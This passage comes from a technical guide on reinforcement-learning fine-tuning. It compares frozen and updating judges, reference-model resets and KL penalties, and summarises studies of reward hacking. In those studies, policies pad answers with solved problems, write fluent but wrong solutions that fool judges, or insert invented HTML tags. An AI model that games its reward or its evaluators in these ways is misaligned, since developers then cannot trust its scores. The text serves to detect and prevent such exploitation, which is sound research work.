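Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, compared a fixed scorer with an updating one. Their reward was self-certainty, which measures how far a model's next-token probabilities are from uniform:

$$\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Models tend to be more certain when they are right, so the score is a rough guide to correctness even without an answer key.

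When the fixed base model computed the score, the policy began exploiting it at around update 100 by appending a second, already solved problem to its answers. Responses suddenly got much longer and validation accuracy collapsed. The score is averaged over tokens, so adding easy text can raise it. If an answer averages 16 per token and an equally long, easy problem averages 24, the combined score is 20. When the current policy computed the score instead, training stayed stable.

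This comparison favours updating, but it covers one measure of confidence, not a judge's verdict on whether an answer is right. Other self-generated rewards have failed even though they changed with the policy. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Accuracy rose at first, but with prolonged training the model learned to be consistent rather than correct, and performance collapsed. Zhao and colleagues also saw a collapse when they rewarded low entropy instead of self-certainty.

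*STEPS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) provides another comparison, but the frozen copy had less influence there. An annotator marked the important steps in a policy's mathematical solutions, and the policy received extra guidance at those steps for the first 40 updates. The reward came from automatic answer checks throughout. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 80.65% when the current policy annotated, 79.67% when the frozen base model did, and 78.75% with no annotator.

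The updating annotator did only slightly better than the frozen one on all five benchmarks, two of which have just 30 problems each. Even its 1.9-point advantage over no annotator has a 95% confidence interval that includes zero (−0.25 to 3.75). In the same experiments, two other methods used a copy of the model as a teacher on every token. One froze the teacher and the other updated it slowly, and both lost 18 to 19 points of validation accuracy from their early peaks. Updating the copy therefore doesn't guarantee stability, and the kinds of error the judge can detect may matter more than whether it is updated.

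### Self-play made wrong answers more convincing

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how training changes the answers a judge accepts. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics questions and then judged its own answers without an answer key. Zhou used DPO to train the model to prefer answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Zhou also checked each final answer against the correct one, but did not use the results for training or judging.

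After two rounds of training, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The judge already overstated accuracy by 51 percentage points before training, and the gap grew to 74 points. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap stayed almost the same, so the judge's reward caused the gap to widen.

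A rising pass rate under self-judging could mean that the answers had become more convincing or that the judge had become more lenient. Zhou separated these explanations by having the frozen base judge score wrong answers from before and after training. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.44 to 0.93 for the 8-billion-parameter model, whose judge had been the strictest at the start. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before and neatly structured, but contained arithmetic mistakes.

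Other judges accepted more of these wrong answers too, even though the policy had never trained against them.

| Judge | False-positive rate before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 0.44 | 0.55 |

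The Llama judge's rate rose much less than the other judges' rates, so some exploits are specific to a model family. But requiring judges from three families to agree still let through more than half of the wrong answers. When Zhou used their unanimous verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers passing all three judges rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter judge not used in training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

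The size of the gap follows from a short calculation. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate and $m$ the share of correct answers it rejects. The pass rate is $a(1-m) + (1-a)f$, and subtracting $a$ gives

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - am \leq 1-a$$

The bound is almost trivial, since a pass rate can't exceed one, but it means a judge can mislead a developer most when the policy is least accurate. If a policy is right 95% of the time, even a judge that accepts everything overstates accuracy by only 5 points.

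Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by requiring an answer format that suppressed reasoning. When the policy could reason first, accuracy started at 84% and the gap after training was only 9 points. Accuracy can also be low without this restriction. A small Qwen3 model that could reason freely solved about 30% of programming problems, and its own judgments overstated that figure by 27.5 points before any training.

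A small gap doesn't always mean the judge is reliable. In the run that started at 84% accuracy, the judge ended up accepting 54% of the wrong answers. If the rare wrong answers are the dangerous ones, such as compliance with a harmful request, this false-positive rate is more informative than the gap.

### Making the judge commit to its own answer

Telling the judge to recompute the solution and reject the policy's answer if unsure helped only a little. In a test on 128 questions, the Qwen3 judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, which remained visible. With this change, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, and its own answer was correct 97% of the time. A Llama judge given the same instruction accepted about 3.5% of wrong answers.

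The difference between the two instructions suggests that seeing the policy's answer had been swaying the judge. Having the judge solve the problem without seeing it worked equally well, with a false-positive rate of about 1% on the full test set.

This method has a limit of its own. A judge that accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so

$$f \leq 1 - s$$

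where $s$ is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy gets wrong. A judge that solves 93% of those questions can accept at most 7% of the wrong answers. The relevant questions may be harder than average, and a frozen copy of the policy may fail on many of them itself, so its overall accuracy could make the limit look too low.

Zhou's set-up was favourable in this respect, because the judge could solve 93% of the problems and the restricted policy only 20%. On the programming problems, a weak judge did not benefit from committing to its own solution first. Zhou had each judge pick from 16 candidate programs, then measured the gap between how often the judge passed the chosen program and how often that program passed hidden tests. Committing first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge,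 whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

When the judge that solved problems blind served as the training reward, it accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers over three runs. This stopped the exploitation, but the policy's accuracy stayed essentially flat.

A 12-billion-parameter Gemma policy gave similar results. When it judged itself, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. With a blind solver as the judge, none of three runs showed inflation. But the blind solver could write up to 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge only 256, so the extra reasoning may explain some of the difference.

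### What makes a frozen judge easier to fool

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether a judge's own quality or its advantage over the policy determines how soon and how badly the policy fools it. The experiment used 12 policy–judge pairs drawn from two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and eight frozen judges. Each judge read a grade-school math problem and a solution, then answered yes or no to whether the final answer was correct. Wang trained the policies with GRPO and no KL penalty, so the results don't show how much a penalty would have slowed the exploitation.

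Before training, Wang set each judge's acceptance threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers. The measure of exploitation was the share of the remaining room for error that training had used up:

$$h = \frac{f_t - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

where $f_0$ and $f_t$ are the false-positive rates at the start and at step $t$. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge went from accepting 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers to accepting 47%, which gives an $h$ of 0.37.

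In the table, onset is the estimated step at which $h$ reached 0.3 and stayed there for two consecutive five-step windows. Depth is the average $h$ over steps 101 to 150. AUC is the probability that the judge, before training, scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one. All results are for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which started with 33% accuracy.

| Judge | AUC | Onset (step) | Depth | Accuracy at step 150 (%) |
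|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 | 30 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 | 21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 | 11 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 | 9 |

Better judges were generally harder to fool. Over all 12 pairs, the correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Larger judges did better within each family, but size was a poor predictor across families, since the depths for judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

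No pair's average accuracy on held-out problems rose by more than 4 points. With correct answers as the reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges probably limited its improvement. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its lack of improvement under the judges may have another cause. Its accuracy fell sharply under weak judges but not with the correct-answer reward.

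The wrong answers were usually fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. The strongest judge accepted one in which the policy's reasoning was correct until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

The results on speed are less clear. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger advantage over its 0.5-billion-parameter policy, in both size and skill, than the 7-billion-parameter one had over its 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Yet the smaller policy reached an $h$ of 0.5 against its judge 3.5 times sooner than the larger policy did. If the judge's advantage determined the speed of exploitation, a larger advantage should have delayed it, or at least not hastened it.

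This is evidence against the simple version of that theory, but 12 pairs are too few to distinguish the two explanations. Wang calculated the advantage from the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy, so for any one policy the advantage rises with AUC, and only comparisons between the two policies can distinguish the explanations. Only one judge was smaller than its policy. It solved problems about as well as the policy and came from a different model series, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the models they grade.

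### Checking the judge during training

A developer using a frozen judge needs a set of questions with known answers that neither the judge nor the training process sees. At regular intervals, the developer records the policy's accuracy on these questions, along with the judge's pass rate and false-positive rate. A rising pass rate with flat accuracy is the pattern Zhou found.

Accuracy on the training samples is a poor substitute for the hidden check. In two of Wang's pairs, training accuracy rose by 14 and 23 points, mostly because the policy had become less random in choosing tokens. Accuracy hardly changed on held-out problems when the policy always chose the most likely token. The hidden check should therefore use the same decoding settings every time, preferably without random sampling.

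The acceptance threshold should also stay fixed. If a developer keeps raising it to hold the pass rate at 70%, the logs will show a steady 70% even if a growing share of the accepted answers is wrong.

Estimating a low false-positive rate takes many wrong answers. If the judge accepts none of 300 wrong answers, its true false-positive rate could still be about 1%. A policy that is 90% accurate has to answer about 3,000 questions to produce that many wrong answers.

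When the judge changes during training, the developer can keep a frozen copy of it and compare the two judges' pass rates on saved answers from step 0 and on current answers.

| | Answers from step 0 | Current answers |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge | 60% | 85% |
| Current judge | 63% | 90% |

The official pass rate has risen from 60% to 90%, and most of that rise comes from changes in the answers. If the frozen judge passed only 62% of the current answers while the current judge passed 86% of the old ones, the judge would have become more lenient. The hidden check is still necessary, because the table doesn't show whether the new answers are better or only more convincing.

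Some of a judge's weaknesses show up before any training. In Zhou's programming experiment, the small model's judgments overstated its success rate by 20 percentage points for a single random program, and by 59 points when it picked one program out of 16. Picking raised the actual success rate only from 27% to 29%. A developer whose judge fails this test shouldn't expect better results from many updates of reinforcement learning.

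### When to retrain the judge

A judge that was accurate at the start can fail on the answers a better policy produces. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, where they used a system called VeriFine to train a model to explain driving decisions. The first judge's scores correlated at 0.72 with human scores on mostly ordinary driving scenes. On harder scenes, with answers from the improved policy, the correlation was 0.07. Retraining the judge raised it to 0.74.

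Every 150 updates, VeriFine scores the policy with a separate evaluator that has fixed weights and access to reference answers. It then compares the change in this score, $\Delta P$, with the change in the judge's reward, $\Delta R$. Retraining begins when the evaluator's score stops improving or when $|\Delta R - \Delta P|$ becomes large. For example, if the judge's reward rises by 6 points while the evaluator's score falls by 1, the judge is probably rewarding something other than quality.

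People then score a sample of the newest policy's answers, including good ones, and an AI agent revises the judge's instructions to better match those scores. The system keeps a revision only if it improves agreement with people on the new sample without making the judge much worse on older ones. The driving experiments used 612 human-scored cases for this calibration, far fewer than the 25,000 training examples in each round.

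The clearest evidence that retraining the judge helped comes from runs that used random training examples and changed only the judge. The untrained policy scored 60.6 out of 100 on the outside evaluation. Training with the first-round judge lowered the score slightly to 58.7, while training with the second- and third-round judges raised it to 65.3 and 68.5. The outside evaluator is itself a model, although its correlation with human scores was 0.82.

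*J-Zero* retrains its judge without human labels. One model writes difficult tasks, another answers them, and a separate reward model judges the answers. After each round, Chu and colleagues train the judge on pairs of responses ranked by how the models produced them. The answering model's response ranks above an attempt by the model that wrote the task, and a response assembled from solutions to subtasks ranks above one written in a single attempt.

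These labels don't come from the judge's own scores, so they can correct its mistakes, but they can also be wrong. A stronger outside model preferred the assembled response in only 21% of pairs in the first round, but in more than 50% in the fourth round and 70% to 80% later. Labels from the other kind of pair were more reliable early on, but the outside model's agreement with them fell from 88% to about 66%.

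The policy trained with a frozen judge kept up for three rounds with one whose judge kept learning, then levelled off. It finished 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. The policy with the learning judge was still improving after ten rounds. The frozen judge's main problem here seems to have been that it could no longer distinguish good answers from better ones.

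These results suggest freezing a judge for a limited stretch of training and replacing it when the outside measurements justify it. Before switching, the developer should score the same stored answers with both judges, because a jump in reward could come entirely from the change of judge.

### When no answer key exists

On questions of value, a developer can't calculate the judge's false-positive rate without first deciding whose opinion counts. For example, there is no answer key for how bluntly a chatbot should tell someone that their business plan is poor. The developer has to use human ratings instead, and disagreement between raters limits how precisely those ratings can measure the judge's errors.

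VeriFine's labelling procedure is a useful example. During calibration, experts could revise their scores after discussing disputed cases. A separate group then scored the test cases without seeing the judge's scores, and those labels stayed fixed. Raters of driving decisions can often settle a dispute by looking at the road, but raters of candour or fairness may simply disagree. A developer should therefore keep the individual ratings as well as the average.

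Committing to an answer first is harder to apply when many answers could be good. The judge could instead write down what a good answer must contain before reading the policy's response. For investment advice, the list might include the risk of loss and how the adviser gets paid. Zhou leaves this approach to future work. The limit of $1-s$ doesn't apply to it, because that limit relies on exact matches.

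A developer can also test the judge on pairs where the better answer is known, for example by removing a warning about a serious risk from an honest answer and checking that the judge prefers the original. This tests only for faults the developer has thought of, so people still need to read recent answers that the judge scored highly.

Approval from a stronger model is weaker evidence. *J-Zero* raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 6.2 to 28.6, but that benchmark uses a language model as its judge, and Zhou's results show that different judges can share blind spots. Wang cites a 2026 study by Yixin Liu and colleagues in which policies trained against reasoning judges did well under a stronger judge, partly by producing adversarial outputs.

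The frozen copy may also have leanings. Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning data could shift a model's stances on political topics, and a judge made from such a model might reward answers that share its stances. To test for this, a developer can write pairs of answers that argue opposite sides equally well, have the frozen copy grade them in both orders, and see whether one side keeps winning.

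## Refreshing, replacing or dropping the reference model

A reference model can go out of date, just as a frozen judge can. As the policy learns, the penalty applies to useful changes as well as harmful ones, so a developer may want to tie the policy less closely to the reference. The methods for doing this differ greatly in how much the objective still depends on the original model.

| Option | What still ties the policy to the original model |
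|---|---|
| Keep the reference fixed | The full penalty, on the training prompts |
| Lower beta | The same penalty at lower strength |
| Reset the reference to the current policy | A pull toward the latest reference, which is itself further from the original after every reset |
| Average the reference with the policy | A pull toward a blend of weights in which the original's share keeps shrinking |
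| Distil from the original later | Nothing during training, then a pull back on prompts the developer chooses |
| Remove the reference | Only the starting weights and the limited size of the updates |

### What a reset costs

A reset has the same effect as freezing a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning, in that each round's reward carries over into the next. If every round reaches its optimum with the same reward and beta, then after $i$ rounds

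$$\pi_i(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{i\, r(y)/\beta}$$

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is also the optimum of a single round from the original model at a strength of $\beta/i$. Five rounds at a beta of 0.5 therefore keep the policy only as close to the original as one round at 0.1. If beta changes between rounds, the reciprocals add up, so a round at 0.5 followed by one at 0.25 equals a single round at about 0.17.

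For the slow-laptop question, with a beta of 1 in every round, the optimal policies are as follows.

| Rounds | Probability of the full diagnosis | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.67 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.30 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.05 | 4.5 |

Training code logs the KL from the latest reference, which can be small even when the policy has moved far from the original model. By the fourth round the logged KL has fallen to 0.05 nats, although the policy now almost always gives a reply that the original gave once in a hundred times. Adding up the logged values also underestimates the change, giving 1.3 nats when the KL from the original is 4.5.

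Resets also compound small errors in the reward. In the earlier backup-warning example, a reward difference of 0.1 cut the share of answers with the warning from 80% to 35% in one round. A second round after a reset cuts it to 7%, and a third to 1%. Habits that don't affect the reward keep their odds no matter how many resets there are, at least at the optimum. The compounding is a good reason to follow Verma's advice and keep the reference fixed if its purpose is to preserve the original model's abilities.

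### Resets in prolonged training

Developers reset the reference anyway because doing so often seems to help a stalled run improve again. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, July 2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at NVIDIA for about 16,000 GPU-hours. When the team simply extended their first run, its score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. They then replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy, reinitialized the optimizer and resumed training, and validation scores rose again. They made further resets over eight runs, mainly when validation scores fell or levelled off. By the end, accuracy had risen by 14.7 percentage points on mathematics and 13.9 on coding.

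Their explanation is that the KL term had begun to dominate the loss. That is a little surprising at a beta of 0.0001, where a divergence of 100 nats lowers the reward by only 0.01. But they used the k3 estimate, which can become huge when the policy nearly stops generating something the reference model often generates, and they saw sudden spikes in the measured KL.

The optimizer may also explain the recovery, because every reset erased its running averages of past gradients. Between runs, the researchers also added training data, penalized answers that failed to end properly and doubled the number of samples per prompt. No run changed the reference alone, so it's unclear how much of the recovery came from the new reference.

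### Fixed penalties and resets compared

Ackermann and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on Reddit summaries. Like Gao and colleagues in their overoptimization experiments, they used a "gold" reward model in place of people, and they also used it to evaluate the final policies. They reset the reference model every 200 updates. The table gives the percentage of the policy's summaries that scored higher than the dataset's own under the gold model.

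| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| GRPO with resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |
| DPO, fixed reference | 45.9 | 68.0 | 48.5 | 71.6 |
| DPO with resets | 45.5 | 66.6 | 49.7 | 73.4 |

Resets helped GRPO a lot for three of the four models, but the advantage disappeared on general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, resets scored 17.4% and a fixed penalty scored 16.9%. With a 3-billion-parameter one, resets scored 49.2% and the fixed penalty scored 52.8%. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole pipeline three times with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and resets beat the fixed penalty only once.

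On the summaries, no fixed beta matched the resets, so resets must do more than weaken the penalty. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with resets at a beta of 0.3 reached about the same proxy reward by step 1,200 as one trained with a fixed reference at 0.06, roughly as the formula predicts. But the model trained with resets had a much higher gold reward. Keeping the original reference and lowering beta to $\beta/i$ in round $i$ worked better than a constant beta, but not as well as resets. The formula describes only the policy that perfect training would end with, so the difference must come from the path the policy takes during training.

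Ackermann and colleagues think that training with resets takes the policy through regions where the reward model is more accurate. After each reset, the gradient was large and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, both the gradient and the reward model's errors on the policy's current answers shrank. Near a sharp peak in the reward, two nearly identical answers often get very different scores, and at least one of those scores is probably wrong. Flat regions contain fewer such pairs. The proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption fits text very well. A reward model can also be wrong over a broad, flat region.

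This account suggests waiting after the reward plateaus before resetting the reference model, because an immediate reset may lose much of the benefit. The gradient kept shrinking after the reward had stopped rising, and intervals of up to 400 updates between resets gave better results than shorter ones, though at a higher cost.

### Regularizing the gradient instead

If flat regions are what matters, a trainer can look for them directly, without a reference model. Ackermann and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss, $g$, shift the weights a small distance $\varepsilon$ along it, and compute a second gradient, $g'$, on the same responses. They then update the weights using

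$$g + \gamma\, \frac{g' - g}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. The added term steers training toward places where the gradient is small.

They tested this on grade-school mathematics with two rewards. One was an automatic answer check. The other was a score from 1 to 5 for the policy's solution, assigned by a frozen judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was given the correct answer. The larger policy started from the same model, so its judge was a frozen copy of its initial version. The table gives accuracy on test problems in percent.

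| Regularization | Answer check, 0.5B policy | Answer check, 1.5B policy | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| None | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When the judge supplied the reward and there was no regularization, the larger policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Policies fooled the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. With a KL penalty, accuracy instead improved by 18 points. When an automatic answer check supplied the reward, the same penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. The penalty seems most worthwhile when the policy can fool whatever supplies the reward.

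Gradient regularization did best in every column, but the comparison slightly favours it because its runs used a higher learning rate and the researchers didn't tune beta for these tasks. The results for the larger policy also come from single runs. More importantly for preserving behaviour, the method never compares the policy with the original model. It may stop a policy from exploiting a judge, but it adds no incentive to keep a refusal or a warning that the reward doesn't measure.

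### Coverage collapse

Huang and colleagues give another reason why the route matters, one that applies even if the reward is perfect. They measure coverage by the average number of samples it takes to get a best response. A model that gives a best response 10% of the time needs ten samples on average.

Suppose a policy gives the best reply 10% of the time, a good reply 70% and a poor reply 20%, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. The average reward is 0.73. If the policy has just one adjustable score per reply, the gradient for each score is the reply's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The gradients are 0.027 for the best reply, 0.119 for the good one and −0.146 for the poor one. The good reply's score increases more than the best reply's because the good reply is more common. One update with a learning rate of 1 raises the average reward to 0.76 but lowers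 the best reply's probability to 9.7%.

As the best reply becomes rarer, its gradient shrinks further. The reply eventually recovers in this example, but Huang and colleagues construct a problem with a single prompt in which recovery takes extremely long. The starting model needs at most six samples on average to produce a best reply, yet ordinary policy-gradient training makes that reply exponentially rare before the model gets close to the maximum reward. The average reward keeps rising throughout, so the only visible sign in the reward curve is a long plateau. They call this coverage collapse, and it occurs even with exact gradients.

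A KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent the probability of the best response from falling almost to zero. To let the policy get within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward, the penalty's coefficient, beta, has to be about as small as $\varepsilon$, and a penalty that weak has a strong effect only once that probability is already close to zero.

Resets allow a strong penalty in each round without limiting the final reward:

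1. The exact target of a round multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a best response never becomes less likely under the target than under the current reference.
2. With a large beta, the target is close to the reference, and the policy can reach it before coverage has time to collapse.
3. The policy becomes the new reference, and the next round starts from there.

If every round ends close enough to its target, Huang and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds the policy's average reward is within

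$$\frac{\beta \log(2C)}{T}$$

of the maximum, where $C$ is the starting model's coverage. If that model needs 100 samples on average, 53 rounds at a beta of 1 bring the policy within 0.1. On at least 78% of prompts, every policy along the way also gives a best response at least half as often as the starting model did.

But "close enough" in this example means that each round has to end within about 0.00000001 nats of its target, and Huang and colleagues note that recipes commonly take only one to four gradient steps per batch. Their complete guarantees for particular algorithms also mostly assume a simplified model that learns new weights on fixed features, and the theory treats a whole response as one choice. I think the theorem explains why resets might help but doesn't predict whether they will in a particular run.

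The guarantee also covers only the responses that score highest under the training reward. If an invented diagnosis gets the top score, the resets preserve it, but they are not guaranteed to preserve an occasional caution that scores slightly lower.

### Resets in direct preference optimization

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, introduced resets for DPO under the name TR-DPO, short for trust-region DPO. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every $\tau$ steps. A soft update averages the weights after every step:

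$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\, \theta + (1 - \alpha)\, \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

Averaging can change the reference more gradually than copying, but how gradually depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, a value they used often, the original weights make up only 0.01% of the reference after ten steps. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, the original weights would still make up 37% after a thousand steps.

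In DPO, a reset makes the reference margin equal to the policy's current margin, so the weight on every pair returns to 0.5, which counteracts premature satisfaction. In the business-plan example, where three quarters of raters prefer the candid answer, one round at a beta of 1 moves the ideal margin from −3 to −1.9. Two more rounds bring it to +0.3, and the policy then ranks the candid answer first. However, resets also repeatedly push the policy toward the wrong answer in mislabelled pairs.

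On AlpacaEval 2, a fine-tuned Llama 3 base model had a length-controlled score of 18.2 with DPO, 27.7 with hard updates and 27.3 with soft updates. The instruction-tuned version gained less, rising from 40.3 to 42.8 with hard updates and 43.5 with soft updates. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from an earlier paper whose set-up they copied, so small differences between the two sets of runs could account for part of the gains.

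They also compared quality with drift on 150 provocative prompts, using GPT-4 to grade qualities including helpfulness and harmlessness. At the same KL from the original, models trained with reference updates scored higher, and their quality peaked at a larger KL. This is encouraging, but the models were trained on preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the test doesn't measure what happened to behaviour those preferences didn't cover.

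Other results are mixed. In the same paper's tests with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, soft updates did worse than ordinary DPO on summaries, winning 40.0% of comparisons and losing 47.8%, while hard updates did better than ordinary DPO. In Ackermann and colleagues' table above, resets changed DPO's win rate by less than 2 points in either direction. They suspect this is because DPO has no reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

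### Limiting how far the reference can move

The clearest failure comes from image generation. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) copied the policy into the reference every 32 steps while training a diffusion model, and the model lost its ability to produce plausible images. They suggest that once the reference had deteriorated, staying close to it no longer kept the policy sensible.

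Their remedy was to measure how far the reference had moved from the original and stop updating it once that distance passed a set limit. A developer can do the same with a language model, but the policy will move further from the original than the reference does. In the laptop example, a limit of 3 nats would allow the second-round reference, at 2.2 nats, and a policy trained toward it would still end up at 4.1 nats.

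Keeping a second, permanent penalty toward the original gives a firmer limit. Kang and colleagues considered this and decided against it because it could restrict exploration. If $\beta_0$ is the strength of the permanent penalty and $\beta_1$ that of the penalty toward the latest reference, the optimum of each round is

$$\pi(y) \propto \left(\pi_0(y)^{\beta_0}\, \pi_{\mathrm{latest}}(y)^{\beta_1}\, e^{r(y)}\right)^{1/(\beta_0+\beta_1)}$$

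Repeating this with the same reward leads to the optimum for the permanent penalty $\beta_0$ alone, so resets affect the path of training but not the policy it ends at. With $\beta_0$ at 0.5, the full diagnosis levels off at 59% and the KL from the original at 2.2 nats. Nobody seems to have tested this combination for preserving values, but it follows directly from the formula and requires only one more forward pass per response.

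### What developers do now

Training recipes for leading open models differ in how they handle the reference. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek resets the reference periodically and keeps a KL penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed the penalty. Lambert reports that GLM-5 was also trained without one, to speed up improvement.

Accounts of the Kimi models, made by Moonshot AI, appear to conflict. Ackermann and colleagues list Kimi K2 among the models that keep a KL penalty, while Lambert writes that the recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. The loss that Huang and colleagues attribute to Kimi K1.5 and K2 probably explains the disagreement:

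$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \left(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\right)\right)^2$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy that generated the current batch and $\bar r$ is its average reward on the prompt. At a beta of 0.5, the loss for a response that scores 0.5 above average is lowest when the response's log-probability has risen by 1 nat. The log-ratio restrains each update, so it is reasonable to call it regularization. But $\pi_t$ changes with every batch, so the loss contains no lasting reference to the original model.

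Lambert links the change in practice to tool use. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and the policy may have changed by the time a long task ends. The software that generates the agent's text can also compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains it. In these runs, drift from the model that wrote the text causes more failures than drift from the starting model. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, instability grew when tasks ran past 10 turns and was absent when they took fewer than 5. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so Lambert and the other developers set beta to zero.

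Lambert also argues that rewards based on automatic checks are much harder to overoptimize than reward models, which agrees with the answer-check columns above. These are arguments about stability and task scores. A developer who copies such a recipe for a chat model also loses whatever protection the penalty gave the model's refusals, and a benchmark of terminal tasks won't detect that.

KL from the reference can still be measured when the penalty is dropped. Lambert shows the logs of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 run with beta at zero, in which KL rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed over about a million episodes.

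### Restoring behaviour from the old snapshot

A developer who finds that training has damaged a behaviour can use the original snapshot as the teacher in on-policy distillation, which Lambert describes as minimizing reverse KL from a teacher. The current policy writes responses to prompts where the snapshot behaved better, and the snapshot's probabilities for each token serve as the training signal.

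This method has trouble restoring something the policy has almost stopped doing. In the earlier medical example, the original advised seeing a doctor 10% of the time and the trained policy only 0.1%. If these are the only two kinds of answer, the gradient on the log-odds of giving that advice is about 0.005 with reverse KL and 0.099, about 21 times as large, with forward KL, which trains on the snapshot's own responses. It therefore makes sense to train first on saved responses from the snapshot until the behaviour appears regularly again, then switch to the policy's own samples.

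Distillation copies the snapshot's faults as well as its strengths on those prompts, and it can undo part of the new skill. The developer should keep the prompt set narrow, mix in some of the new task, and test on prompts left out of the distillation.

### Deciding whether to reset

A newer model can replace the original snapshot as the reference for the penalty, but the original has to remain available for measurement.

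1. Before training, store the snapshot where a reset can't overwrite it, with its saved answers and log-probabilities on the retention prompts.
2. If a reward model or judge supplies the reward, start with a fixed reference and a penalty. If exact answer checks supply it and the task score is all that matters, starting with a beta of zero is reasonable.
3. When progress stalls, look at the held-out score first. If it has fallen while the training reward rose, go back to the last good checkpoint. A reset at that point would make the damaged policy the new standard.
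4. If both scores have levelled off, run two short branches from the same checkpoint, one with a reset and one with a smaller beta toward the original. Reinitialize the optimizer in both or in neither. Prefer the smaller beta unless the reset does clearly better, because it keeps the original in the objective.
5. Before adopting a new reference, test it as carefully as the first one, including its refusals after a supplied harmful opening and its behaviour on topics outside the training data.
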